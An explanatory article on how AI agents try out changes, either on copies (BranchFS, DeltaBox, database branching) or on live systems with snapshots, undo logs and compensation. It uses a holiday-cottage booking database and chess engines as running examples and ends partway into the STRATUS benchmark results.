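# How AI agents try out hypothetical changes: simulating on a copy or on the live state

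## Two ways for an agent to try out a change

An AI agent can test a change to a computer system in two ways. It can make the change on a copy and look at the result, or make it on the real system, look at the result, and then put everything back. Chess programmers have argued over the same choice since the 1990s, mostly about speed, because both ways give a chess program the same answer. For an agent working on a company's systems, the answers can differ, and the wrong choice can lose data or charge somebody's card.

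The word "agent" was used loosely until recently. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison settled on defining it as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as running a shell command, editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026): the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input.

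An agent may need to try a change because it has two plans and no good way to rank them except by running both. Wang (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, calls this agentic exploration, in which the agent follows several solution paths in parallel and keeps only the one that works. In other cases, the agent uses each result to choose its next attempt. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes agents in software engineering and chip design that open a tool, make a small change, read the feedback, and then continue, return to an earlier state or split into parallel alternatives. When returning to an earlier state means restarting the tool from a saved file, these agents either try fewer alternatives or use a lot of time and memory. Recovering from mistakes requires much the same mechanisms as exploring alternatives, and *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, uses one set of operations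 for both.

### The booking service

Suppose a company rents out holiday cottages online, and an engineer asks an agent whether to migrate the database to a new layout now, while customers are booking. The agent can't tell just from reading the migration script whether running it would lock a table and keep customers waiting, fail on an odd row from years ago, or break the page that lists free weeks.

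The engineer has asked a *what-if*, a question about what would follow from a change that nobody has made permanently. The *live state* is the state that real users, services and decisions depend on. Here, it is the database with tonight's bookings and the servers that read it.

The agent could run the migration on a *copy*, or *branch*, which is a separate version of the state whose changes should not reach the live state. Duplicating a large database takes time and space, so systems such as Wang's use *copy-on-write*. The two versions share everything until part of one changes, and the system then duplicates only that part.

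The agent could instead migrate the live database. It would first take a *snapshot*, a record of the state at one moment from which the system can restore it. Then it would run the script and watch the booking page for ten minutes. If the page breaks, the agent performs a *rollback*, which restores the earlier state from the snapshot or from a log of old values. If the page works, the agent can *commit* the changes, making them a lasting part of the live state. Committing is easy because the changes are already in place. An agent that worked on a copy still has to apply its changes to the live database, which will have changed since the copy was made.

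Either way, the trial should begin and end in a *safe state*, roughly one in which harm is under control and the system can still finish or stop. The old layout with new bookings paused would be safe, but a half-migrated table that customers are still writing to would not. Engineers also use the term in several stricter senses, but this rough definition is enough to follow the example.

### Three places where state lives

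State exists in the environment, the agent's context and the outside world, and a rollback can restore one of these but not another.

Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses "environment" for the task world the agent acts in: files, shells, code repositories and databases. Liu separates this from the harness, the software that turns the model's output into tool calls and manages its memory. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) adds process memory, terminal context and caches to the environment, and argues that a correct branch must include everything a live session depends on, including open files and shell variables. A copy of the cottage database without the matching server memory could pair the new tables with programs that still expect the old ones. The environment can also span machines. In *Planarian*'s example, an agent creates a file and updates a database,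 and a rollback has to undo both while keeping the software packages the agent installed before the snapshot.

The *agent context* is the text and memory the model works from, including its record of what it has done. Much of this is the conversation so far, which the model rereads at each step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) also describes notes that an agent saves outside the conversation and reads back later. These notes complicate rollback because a notes file can serve as memory while sitting on the same disk as the project's files. Rewinding the conversation may leave the file in place, and rolling back the disk may erase a lesson worth keeping.

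The outside world is everything else, including customers' inboxes, the card company's ledger, and the people who have already read a message. The *boundary* is the limit of what a copy or a snapshot covers. An *external effect* is an effect outside the boundary, such as a sent message or a payment, so rollback cannot undo it. The remaining option is *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier, irreversible one. For example, the company can refund a payment, but the customer's statement will still show both the payment and the refund.

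Rollback is already a common feature of coding agents, but products differ in what it restores. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rewind menu can restore the code, the conversation or both, according to Anthropic's documentation. File checkpointing in Anthropic's developer kit for building such agents rewinds files but leaves the conversation intact. Cline, another coding agent, presents this combination as an advantage because the user can revert the code and keep the context. According to *Checkpoints and rewind* (2026), the coding tool Kiro restores files and conversation together so that they match. Kiro also offers a fork, which starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the files alone. Files and conversation can also become mismatched by accident. In *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply confirms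 a known bug in which the chat looks reverted but the files stay modified.

Keeping the conversation after a file rollback can help an agent avoid repeating a failed attempt, provided the conversation also includes the fact that the attempt was undone.

Checkpoints may not cover even all changes to files. Claude Code's checkpoints cover edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, and Kiro has the same gap. This matters for the cottages because engineers commonly run migrations from the command line. Rewinding would undo the agent's edits to the migration script but leave the database migrated.

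### A closed case: the chess engine

A chess engine chooses a move by trying it, trying each reply, then each answer to the reply, down to some depth, and scoring the positions it reaches. Every trial is a what-if, and an engine runs millions of them a second. The two ways of doing it look like this, with *d* for the depth and *m* for the move:

```
copying:  board[d+1] = board[d]
          play(m, board[d+1])
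          score = -search(board[d+1])

undoing:  play(m, board)
          score = -search(board)
          take_back(m, board)
```

The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for one side is bad for the other. The copying engine never changes the earlier board, so it has nothing to restore, while the undoing engine has only one board and must reverse each move exactly.

To undo a chess move, a program needs a small snapshot as well as the reverse move. If a king moves and then returns to its square, the board looks right, but it doesn't show whether the player could still castle beforehand. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Unmake Move* lists castling rights, the right to capture a pawn *en passant* and the move counter for draws among the things a program must save before the move or keep somewhere else.

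Robert Hyatt tested whether the two ways give the same results in *copy/make vs make/unmake test results* (2009). His chess engine, Crafty, undid its moves after trying them, so he rewrote it to copy the board instead. Both versions searched exactly the same trees over a couple of hundred positions. The remaining differences between the two ways are the computing resources they use and the risk of bugs.

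The performance figures are out of date because they depend on the machines of their time. Crafty originally used copying because Hyatt brought the method over from Cray supercomputers, which had memory bandwidth to spare. On a PC, the copies competed with the program's other memory traffic, and in the mid-1990s Crafty switched to undoing moves. According to a note in its source code, which Hyatt quotes in *performance of copy-make* (2011), the reason was that the program had been copying ten maps of the pieces' locations when a move typically changes one. The size of the gain is uncertain. Hyatt (2002), in *Using a position array vs. make/unmake move*, recalled a speed-up of more than twofold, but in 2009 Hyatt cited old notes that put the slowdown from copying at just over 10%. The notes are probably more reliable than the recollection.

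In the 2009 test, copying made Crafty about 5% slower on one processor core. On eight cores, it reduced speed from 16.2 to 15.6 million positions a second in a middlegame, and from 18.5 to 14.4 million in an endgame. Hyatt tried again in January 2014 and found copying almost 10% slower. In the same thread, *copy/make vs make/unmake*, Aaron Becker reported an advantage of about 5% for explicit undo in another engine, while Jazz's developer, whose engine had a board of only 96 bytes, had seen hardly any difference.

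Board size explains some of this spread. In ChrisJ's forum thread *Copy Board vs Unmake Move* (2010), a programmer posting as RobertP profiled an engine with a 728-byte board. Copying took 5.5% of the running time and making moves took 15.7%, so an undo routine would have had to run about three times as fast as the move routine to match copying. RobertP then cut the board to 216 bytes, which reduced copying to 3.7% and making moves to 9.2%, and made the whole engine 8% faster. Komodo's board took 208 bytes. Its author, Don Dailey, also writing in *performance of copy-make*, estimated that undo would gain at most 2% and guessed that the true gain was zero.

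As Hyatt and others pointed out, those profiles miss some of the delay that copying causes. Copies push other data out of the processor's cache, which slows other parts of the program. Dailey conceded that 2% was therefore not a strict ceiling. He had also padded Komodo's board with useless bytes to look for the effect. Doubling the board's size slowed the program by 0.7%, and tripling it slowed the program by 1.4%.

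Copying has a clearer advantage in avoiding bugs. RobertP admitted to copying partly out of laziness, since a copy takes one line of code and an undo routine is complex and easy to get wrong. When Crafty copied the board, its code had many places where it made a move and simply threw the board away. After the switch to undoing moves, Hyatt had to pair every move with its reversal "or things crash". Dailey began converting Komodo to undo in 2011 and soon doubted that the change was worth losing so much simplicity.

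By September 2025, one poster in chessbit's thread *Writing the fastest move generator. Up to 4BNodes/s* thought the community had settled on copying, because modern processors copy even large boards quickly and copying suits the neural networks that now score positions. But Stockfish's source code (2025) prevents its board object from being copied. The engine keeps one board and uses one routine to make a move and another to undo it. For each move, it also stores a small record of what the undo routine can't work out.

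### What the chess board lacks

The cottage company's customers write to the database all day, whereas nobody else moves a piece on the engine's board while it searches. A *later writer* is another party who changes the live state after the agent does and before the rollback. If the agent migrates the database at 10:00, a customer books at 10:04, and the agent restores the 10:00 snapshot at 10:10, the booking is lost. Users of coding agents can lose work the same way. GitHub warns that rewinding a session of its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, also reverts any edits people made by hand since the snapshot, and that the rewind can't be undone.

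Trying out a queen sacrifice in chess has no external effects, but a trial booking on the migrated live database may send a confirmation and take a deposit.

A chess programmer can also list every value that a move changes. In Crafty in 2009, the part that Hyatt saved and restored was 20 bytes. An agent has no such list for a running web service, and anything it leaves out of the boundary can allow *state leakage*, in which state passes between the what-if and the live system, in either direction. The copy might share a job queue with the live service, so that a live program picks up a test booking and reserves a real cottage. Or a live cache might answer the copy's queries, and the agent would mistake the old layout's speed for the new one's.

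After an agent rolls back a change, its context may still contain conclusions that were true only while the change was in place. Suppose it tries a migration, notes that "the bookings table stores dates in UTC", and undoes the migration ten minutes later. An hour after that, it may write a query that relies on the note. This is called *contamination*, which means keeping something that holds only under a supposition and using it as plain fact. Chess engines also keep results from lines they have abandoned, but they store each one under a key computed from the position and reuse it only when that position recurs. An agent could restrict its conclusions in a similar way with an *assumption label*, a mark on a conclusion that names the assumptions it depends on. The agent would then note that the table stores dates in UTC *if the migration is in place*.

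## Running the what-if on a copy

A chess engine that copies its board runs a few percent slower in exchange for simpler code. An agent that works on a copy gains more than simpler code, because if an attempt goes wrong, it can delete the copy and has nothing to repair. It can also run several attempts at once on separate copies, whereas the live database can have only one layout at a time.

These advantages are largest when most attempts fail. In a tree search, an agent tries several actions from the same state, scores the results, and goes back to whichever state looks most promising. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which tree search raised the success rate on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, from 3.4% to 30.6%. The paper credits the gain to forking and discarding many states efficiently, rather than to better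 reasoning by the model.

How fast an agent can search like this depends heavily on how it makes the copies. *TimeTravelContainer*, from NVIDIA, describes an agent that drives a chip-design program. Cloning the session through a saved file took 86.5 seconds. Cloning the running program with copy-on-write took 1.03 seconds, and the copies together used 31–72% less memory.

### Copying files: BranchFS

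Wang's system, BranchFS, is a filesystem, the software other programs use to read and write files. It copies files and runs without administrator rights. Suppose the agent at the cottage company has three ideas for the migration script and plans to try them all in the project's directory.

BranchFS first freezes the original directory so that nobody can write to it while branches exist. It then gives each attempt a branch, which starts as an empty layer for that attempt's changes. It copies no files at this stage, so branching a large project takes about as long as branching a small one. Wang measured 292 microseconds for a directory of 100 files and 310 for one of 10,000.

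When an attempt first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch's layer and makes the change there. Branches can have branches of their own, so the current version of a file may be in any of several layers. BranchFS looks in the current branch's layer, then in its parent's, and so on down to the original directory, and uses the first version it finds. Deletion needs an extra step because the original file is still there at the bottom. BranchFS puts a marker called a tombstone in the branch's layer, and a lookup that reaches the tombstone stops and reports that the file doesn't exist. With a branch A and a branch A1 made from it, the layers might look like this:

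```
layer of A1          page.html (changed)
layer of A           migrate.sql (changed)   notes.txt (tombstone)
original directory   migrate.sql   notes.txt   page.html   prices.csv
```

A program running in A1 reads A1's `page.html`, A's `migrate.sql` and the original `prices.csv`, and it finds no `notes.txt`. A program running in A reads the original `page.html`.

If an attempt fails, the agent aborts its branch, and BranchFS discards the layer while the other attempts continue. If an attempt succeeds, the agent commits its branch, and BranchFS applies the branch's deletions to the parent, then copies the changed files there. The commit is atomic, so it takes effect completely or not at all. BranchFS also advances a counter on the parent, which invalidates the sibling branches because they started from files that are no longer current. Wang calls this rule first-commit-wins.

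The rule suits an agent that will accept any script that passes the tests. It's a poor way to find the script that locks the bookings table for the shortest time, because the first attempt to finish may not be the best one. For that, Wang and a co-author provide a library that runs all the candidates, scores them, and commits only the one with the best score.

In Wang's tests, committing a one-kilobyte change took 317 microseconds and committing a megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds. Aborting took less than a millisecond in both cases. Wang estimates that a call to the model takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds, so committing or aborting would barely slow an agent down. File reads slowed more noticeably. BranchFS read a large file at 19% of the normal speed, or 82% in a mode that lets unchanged files bypass it. These figures are preliminary and come from one small machine, but model calls take so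 much longer than commits and aborts that better measurements probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

BranchFS's limitations matter more than its speed. It copies whole files, which works well for source code but badly for databases. Changing one row of a database stored in a 50-gigabyte file would copy all 50 gigabytes. BranchFS also can't combine the results of two branches. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can lead out of the branch to files that BranchFS hasn't copied. BranchFS doesn't stop running programs either, so a web server started during an attempt will keep running after the agent discards that attempt's files.

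Wang proposes a new Linux system call, `branch()`, to handle programs. It would start each attempt's processes inside their own branch, prevent attempts from interfering with each other's processes, and kill everything that a losing attempt had started. It could also copy memory. Developers can do some of this with existing Linux features, but it takes several steps, and a process can escape by starting another one between steps. A single system call would close that gap. Wang had not built `branch()` when the paper appeared.

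### Copying running programs as well: DeltaBox

An agent often builds up useful state in a running program, such as a Python session with three years of bookings loaded and indexed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that files and memory depend on each other. If the agent rolls back only the files, the session still holds the contents of files that no longer exist, while rolling back only the session makes it resume with files that have changed since.

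DeltaBox restores files and memory together. In tree searches on coding tasks, a single step changed, on average, 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox records only the changes. For files, it uses layers, as BranchFS does, but it can swap the layers underneath a running program, and it copies 4-kilobyte blocks instead of whole files. For memory, it makes a copy-on-write duplicate of the running process and freezes the duplicate. To go back, it duplicates the frozen process and runs the new copy. It also writes the memory to disk in the background so that it can discard frozen processes when they take up too much room.

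The records of the files and the memory have to come from the same moment. DeltaBox takes both between actions, while the agent is waiting for the model's reply and the process is idle. After a rollback, the restored process receives no command until the matching files are in place.

Dong and colleagues timed DeltaBox on tree searches over SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. They compared it with E2B and CubeSandbox, which snapshot a whole virtual machine, and with the crude method of restoring the files and rerunning every earlier command.

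| Method | Saving a state | Returning to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Restoring files and rerunning commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox's 10.8 milliseconds don't delay the agent, because they pass while it waits for the model. Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time with the other systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

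This speed also makes it practical to clean up after an observation, such as a test run. Tests leave caches and temporary files that can affect the next attempt. DeltaBox saves the state before the tests, rolls it back afterwards, and keeps only the test results.

DeltaBox covers less of the system than a virtual machine does, because branches of one task share an operating-system kernel and DeltaBox doesn't record files outside the task's directory. It also needs an extra kernel module, which many companies won't let an agent's software install. *TimeTravelContainer* runs on an ordinary machine without special rights, but it takes around a second per copy.

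### When a copy leaves something out

*Agentic Data Environments* describes an agent that has looked up a database's layout in Python and now wants to try other layouts. If it copies only the database, Python keeps using the layout it looked up earlier. If it copies only the Python process, the new process is still connected to the original database and makes the trial changes there. To make a complete copy, the software has to follow connections like this one and copy whatever they lead to. Copying the entire machine avoids tracing the connections but takes longer. Neither method copies an outside service such as the card company.

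DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind that work, tested in June 2026 how much an incomplete copy hurts. It had built StateFork, a common interface that lets the same agent run on different copying systems, and its own copying system, Waypoint. Waypoint saves the files, the memory of running programs, and the terminal session, including the current directory, the variables the agent has set and the jobs it has left running. Copying the shell's memory isn't enough to save the session, because the shell also depends on the terminal device it is attached to.

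DAPLab ran one tree-search algorithm on TerminalBench with three of these systems. For comparison, it ran the agent 20 times from a clean start and took the best attempt. The 20 fresh runs solved under 30% of the tasks in a little over two hours. Docker, which saved only the files, did about as well. A version of Podman that saved files and memory, but not the terminal session, did worse. Waypoint matched the 20 fresh runs in under 10 minutes and then solved more tasks than they had.

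Surprisingly, the agent did worse when the system saved more. DAPLab says this happened because Podman took longer to save each state and the missing terminal session confused the agent. It did not measure the two effects separately, and the delay may account for much of the difference. *Agentic Data Environments* reports that Podman took 8.84 seconds to save a gigabyte of files and memory, while DAPLab's own prototype took 1.46 seconds. DAPLab was also testing its own product. The experiment is therefore good evidence that complete copies help, but weaker evidence that a partial copy is worse than a fresh start.

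A partial copy will probably mislead the agent, though. After a fresh start, the environment and the agent's context are both clean, so they agree. A partial restore leaves the agent with a context that records setting a variable and starting a server, but an environment that matches only part of that record. When the next command fails, the obvious explanation is whatever the agent changed last.

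At the cottage company, the agent might copy the database together with a running web server, and migrate the copy. The server still has the old layout in memory, so the page of free weeks breaks. The agent reports that the migration breaks the page, when restarting the server would have fixed it. Building everything from scratch would have taken longer, but the new server would have read the new layout and given the agent the right answer. Testing the copy before the migration would catch some missing pieces, such as a variable that wasn't copied, but not this problem, because the layout in the server's memory matches the database until the migration runs.

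Some databases can create branches, so a copy of the agent's environment can have a matching database branch. Other services can only undo changes one at a time, which leaves the copy incomplete. *Planarian* disconnects the copy from such a service so that two attempts can't interfere with each other there. This limits what the agent can explore, but keeps it from mistaking another attempt's changes for its own.

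### Copying a database

The cottage company's bookings are in a database, so the agent might use a database system with built-in branching. Ang and colleagues tested four such systems, along with two ways of getting a similar effect from ordinary PostgreSQL. They designed five workloads to resemble what agents do. In one, the agent looks for the transaction that damaged a database. It branches from a known good state, replays half of the log, checks for the damage, and keeps halving the range. This way, it can find the damaging transaction among 1,000 with about ten branches.

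No system finished all five workloads within two hours. The two most capable, Neon and Dolt, failed for opposite reasons. Neon gives each branch its own server, which keeps reads fast but makes creating a branch 25 times slower than in Dolt, and its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches. It completed 33 of the 1,000 steps in a tree search. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads became up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. It completed 170 steps of the same search.

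Testing one migration takes one branch, so these limits hardly affect the cottage company. How the copy is made matters more. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database quickly on a suitable filesystem, but only while nobody is connected to the original, so the company would have to disconnect its customers, which is the kind of disruption the copy is meant to prevent. Neon avoids this by marking a point in the database's log of changes and reconstructing the branch from the log up to that point.

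Ang and colleagues deliberately left other users out of their tests. All branches come from one starting state and nobody else writes to the database, whereas the cottage company's customers also write to its database.

### Bringing the result back

The agent copies the bookings database at 10:00 and migrates the copy. At 10:04 a customer books Rose Cottage on the live site. By 10:10 the agent has a working migration. Replacing the live database with the copy would lose the 10:04 booking, just as restoring an old snapshot would.

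BranchFS avoids the problem by blocking writes to the original while branches exist. Here that means taking no bookings from 10:00 to 10:10, so the customer at 10:04 either waits or gives up. The company might accept a ten-minute pause at three in the morning, but it wouldn't accept one that lasts for hours while an agent explores.

A lock is a narrower freeze that covers only the data in use. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locks on ten workloads in which several agents worked on the same state. The agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for data that another had locked. They finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents that took turns, so the locks removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel.

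In 1981 Kung and Robinson described optimistic concurrency control, which avoids locks. Each transaction keeps a list of everything it reads and writes its changes to a private buffer. Before it commits, the database checks whether another transaction has since changed anything on the list. If not, the database applies the changes; otherwise it discards them and the transaction starts again.

The migration read the whole bookings table, so the 10:04 booking makes the check fail. The agent takes a new copy at 10:10 and is ready again at 10:20, but somebody else has booked by then. On a busy evening it might never finish. Restarting a database transaction wastes only milliseconds, but restarting an agent wastes minutes of the model's work. In the workloads of Lyu and colleagues, this method restarted agents 0.95 times per trial. The agents were slower than if they had taken turns, and they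 used 1.83 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a gentler version for agents that edit shared files. When the system rejects an agent's change, it gives the agent the current file and a list of what has changed since the agent read it. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits.

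An unnecessarily strict check also causes needless restarts, because many changes don't affect the agent's plan. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several checks on 16 kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, such as publishing a dataset or granting somebody access. Just before each operation, they made another change. Some of these changes made the operation unsafe, for instance by marking the data as invalid, and others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit record. A check on the version number of what the agent had read blocked 80% of the harmless cases. A check on a list of conditions that make the operation safe blocked none. Both stopped every unsafe write that the list covered. But somebody has to write the list, and when the researchers added five hazards that weren't on it, the check on conditions missed all five.

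The experiments also show that a version check can fail if the program checks first and writes afterwards, because another writer can get in between. When the researchers forced this to happen, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check, so the check and the write must be a single step. The surrounding software should also keep the version number instead of relying on the model to repeat it. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes that number happened to match the new version, and the check let an unsafe write through.

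The database can only check reads it has a record of. *S-Bus* (2026) uses agents' web requests to reconstruct what they have read, and on one workload this covered only 26.1% of their reads. Some systems skip the check for an agent that writes nothing. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) includes cases in which one agent read a ticket and handed the work on, and then another agent rewrote the ticket. The first agent had written nothing, so the system never checked whether its information was still current.

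A successful check can also go out of date. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, show that a merge that is safe when the software checks it can become unsafe after one more tool call. The software therefore has to check again when the merge takes effect.

Suppose the cottage company checks only that every current booking fits the new layout. The 10:04 booking passes, so the agent doesn't have to start again. But the booking is still missing from the copy, so the company needs a way to combine the two databases.

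**Merging.** A merge compares each version with the state they both started from and keeps the changes from both. Since 10:00, the live database has gained a row and the copy's layout has changed, so the merged database should have the new row in the new layout. Of the systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supports finding the differences between branches and merging them. Even in Dolt, somebody has to specify how to convert rows from the old layout to the new one.

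A merge can also go wrong without reporting a conflict. For example, the migration might build a table of free weeks to make the page load faster. It uses the bookings as they stood at 10:00, so the table lists Rose Cottage as free in the second week of August. The live site has since added a row to the bookings for that week, but the agent's changes are in a separate table. No row changed on both sides, so the merge goes through, and the site offers the week to a second customer.

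Lyu and colleagues recorded the same kind of failure on a cluster of servers. One agent was replacing a faulty version of some software. Another was preparing a trial release and copied the version number from the service the release was based on, a few seconds before the first agent corrected that number. The first agent had listed the services to repair before the trial release existed, so it didn't repair the release. Both agents reported success, but the trial release still had the faulty version. Comparing their changes wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they had changed different things and the problem came from what one of them had read.

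The best option for the cottage company is to discard the copy's data, keep the script, and have the agent repeat the migration on the live database at 10:10. The script then converts the 10:04 booking along with the others and builds the table of free weeks from current bookings. The company must still pause writes or make the migration atomic while the script runs, but it doesn't have to pause writes while the agent explores on the copy.

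The trial on the copy showed that the script can convert every booking made before 10:00. But no customers were using the copy, so the agent still doesn't know how long the live site will be slow, and the script might fail on the 10:04 booking. The agent should check its conditions again on the live database and have a way to undo the migration.

This works well for a migration because a script does the same thing each time. It's harder when the agent has reached its result through forty commands and several corrections. A model may do the work differently if it repeats it, so the agent should first reduce the work to a script and test it on a fresh copy. The script also has to be safe to run again if it stops halfway. Lyu and colleagues distinguish writes that set a value outright from writes that build on what is already there. Setting a cottage's price to £90 twice does no harm, but creating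 a booking twice leaves two bookings.

When a change affects only part of an agent's work, the agent may have to redo only that part. CoAgent, a system built by Lyu and colleagues, notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent judges whether the change matters and, if it does, redoes only the steps that depended on it. On the same ten workloads, CoAgent's agents finished 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% of their correctness. The method depends on the model's judgement, and in 5% of trials an inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered. CoAgent's agents also write to the live state as they go, with an undo action prepared for each write, so they lose the main protection of a copy but never have to transfer results back to the live state.

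## Changing the live state and rolling it back

The trial on the copy gave the cottage company a working migration script, but no customers were using the copy. A trial on the live site involves real customers, the servers' memory, the caches, the overnight jobs and the setting that somebody changed by hand two years ago, even if the agent doesn't know about them. A copy may lack some of these because it contains only what somebody thought to include.

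Some repairs are very hard to test anywhere but on the live state. Suppose the booking site is down and the agent wants to know whether a repair will bring it back. Testing the repair on a copy requires a copy that is broken in the same way, which is hard to make if the fault comes from heavy traffic or sits in the memory of a program that has been running for weeks. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) report eight test problems in which the fault vanished as soon as their agent restarted the failing program. A copy built from freshly started programs would probably not have had the fault.

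Lyu and colleagues make a related point about Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. An agent debugging a cluster has to apply a change and see how the cluster reacts before it can choose its next step, so it can't hold its changes in a private buffer and apply them all at the end. They add that nobody can fork an active cluster or a production database. This is close to true of a cluster with its traffic, but Neon can branch a database.

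A live trial also does less harm when the system is already broken, because a failed repair makes little difference to customers who already can't book. But a bad repair can still take a slow site down completely or damage the bookings, so the agent needs a way to undo it.

### Three ways back

Restoring a snapshot returns everything it covers to its saved state. The agent doesn't need a record of what it changed, which helps when it has run a script whose effects it can't list. But the restore also erases any changes other users or programs have made there since the snapshot.

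An undo log is more selective because it leaves rows that the agent never touched as they are. Before each change, the system records the value it is about to replace. To roll back, it restores the recorded values from newest to oldest. Suppose an agent lowers the price of Rose Cottage from £90 to £85 and then to £80. The log contains £90, then £85. The system sets the price back to £85 and then to £90. If it started with the oldest entry instead, the price would end at £85. The log covers only changes made through the system that keeps it, so an edit made another way has no entry.

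Compensation needs only an action with the opposite effect, such as deleting a record that the agent created, so it works without a snapshot or access to the service's internal records. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem described the saga, a long job split into a series of short transactions, each with its own compensating transaction. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Other users can see the states in between, and the final state may differ from the original. For example, a customer's statement may still show both the payment and the refund.

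In practice, software combines these methods. To compensate for a price change, for instance, it needs the old price, so it must also keep a log.

Both a log and a compensation depend on knowing whether the change took effect. If the connection drops after the agent sends a command, the service may have carried it out or may never have received it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by letting the service make the change and then losing its reply. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On the tasks they could do, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time. A journal on the agent's side barely helped, with a recovery rate of 43.9% compared with 42.8% for simply trying again. The journal recorded the agent's requests, but in this test it could not query the service to find out what had happened.

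In the database migration task, a uniqueness rule made the database reject the second attempt, so simple retries never applied the migration twice. Larger commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. A rule in the database therefore protects the cottage company better than telling the agent to be careful.

### Why a transaction can't stay open while a model thinks

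Databases already let programs try changes on live data. In a transaction, a program makes several changes and then either commits them all or rolls them all back. Until it commits, *isolation* hides the changes from other users. Suppose an agent changes a price inside a transaction at 10:00 and rolls it back at 10:02. A customer who checks at 10:01 still sees the old price, so nobody acts on the trial price.

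The difficulty is that an agent can keep other transactions waiting a long time before it commits its changes or rolls them back. Two transactions can't change the same row at once, so the second has to wait until the first finishes. That wait is normally very short. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, contrasts the microseconds that a database transaction takes with the seconds or minutes that a model takes to respond. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents also read widely, searching whole code repositories and listing everything in a cluster. An agent that locks whatever it reads will therefore lock a lot, which helps explain the frequent deadlocks in their tests.

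Migrations are particularly bad because many changes to a table's layout in PostgreSQL lock the whole table until the transaction ends, blocking even reads. If the agent migrated the bookings table and then spent ten minutes thinking before rolling back, customers couldn't look up or book a free week during that time.

Even if the database made nobody wait, running the migration in a transaction and rolling it back wouldn't show how the new layout affects customers. Isolation would hide the new layout from the web server, so the booking page would keep using the old one. The agent would learn only that the script runs, which it already knew from the copy. To find out the effect on customers, it has to commit the migration and let them use the new layout.

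Some tools commit a change before the agent can decide whether to keep it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents change a database in SQLite, a small database program. The tool committed each update before returning a result, so a `ROLLBACK` command sent afterwards had no open transaction to undo. Reversing the update then takes a second change, and other people may have used the database in between. This is also called a rollback, but the database doesn't guarantee that nobody saw the first change.

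### STRATUS: keeping a repair only if it doesn't make things worse

Chen and colleagues' system, STRATUS, repairs cloud services without waiting for a person. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if necessary. An ordinary program controls which agent runs when. Only the repair agent and the undo agent may change anything, and they never work at the same time.

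Before each repair, STRATUS records the state and calculates how bad the failure is:

```
severity = w1 × (number of alerts)
         + w2 × (number of broken service agreements)
         + w3 × (number of unhealthy machines)
```

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS recalculates the severity. STRATUS commits the repair if the severity is the same or lower; otherwise, the undo agent reverses it.

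In one of the paper's examples, a repair shuts a service down, updates it and starts it again. The severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, and STRATUS keeps the repair because it compares only the initial and final severity. In another example, the repair installs a faulty version and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS rolls the repair back, which returns the severity to 15.

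Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value. They argue that reading changes nothing, that STRATUS keeps only repairs that haven't raised the severity, and that reversing a repair returns the system to its earlier state. The last step assumes that the undo restores that state exactly and that no other agent is making changes. STRATUS hides the severities during a repair only from its other agents, although the paper calls them "hidden". The service's users experience the severities of 22 and 30, which a database transaction would have kept from them.

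STRATUS uses a stack to undo repairs. For each command, it adds an entry with the command, the object it changes, and that object's previous state. The undo agent takes entries off the top and restores each object in turn. This suits Kubernetes because engineers declare the state they want, such as three running copies of the booking server, and Kubernetes works towards it. An undo can often just declare the old state again. STRATUS makes some commands reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it, and refuses commands that it can't reverse.

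The stack restores only the objects the agent changed, so it doesn't affect other people's work elsewhere in the cluster. But the stack mostly contains settings. If a bad repair makes the booking server store wrong dates for five minutes, restoring the server's settings won't correct those dates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications may need separate compensating actions.

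The STRATUS paper tests the agent on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which put faults into running test systems. To measure how much undoing helps, the paper also tests STRATUS with a single attempt per problem, and with repeated attempts but no undo between them.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
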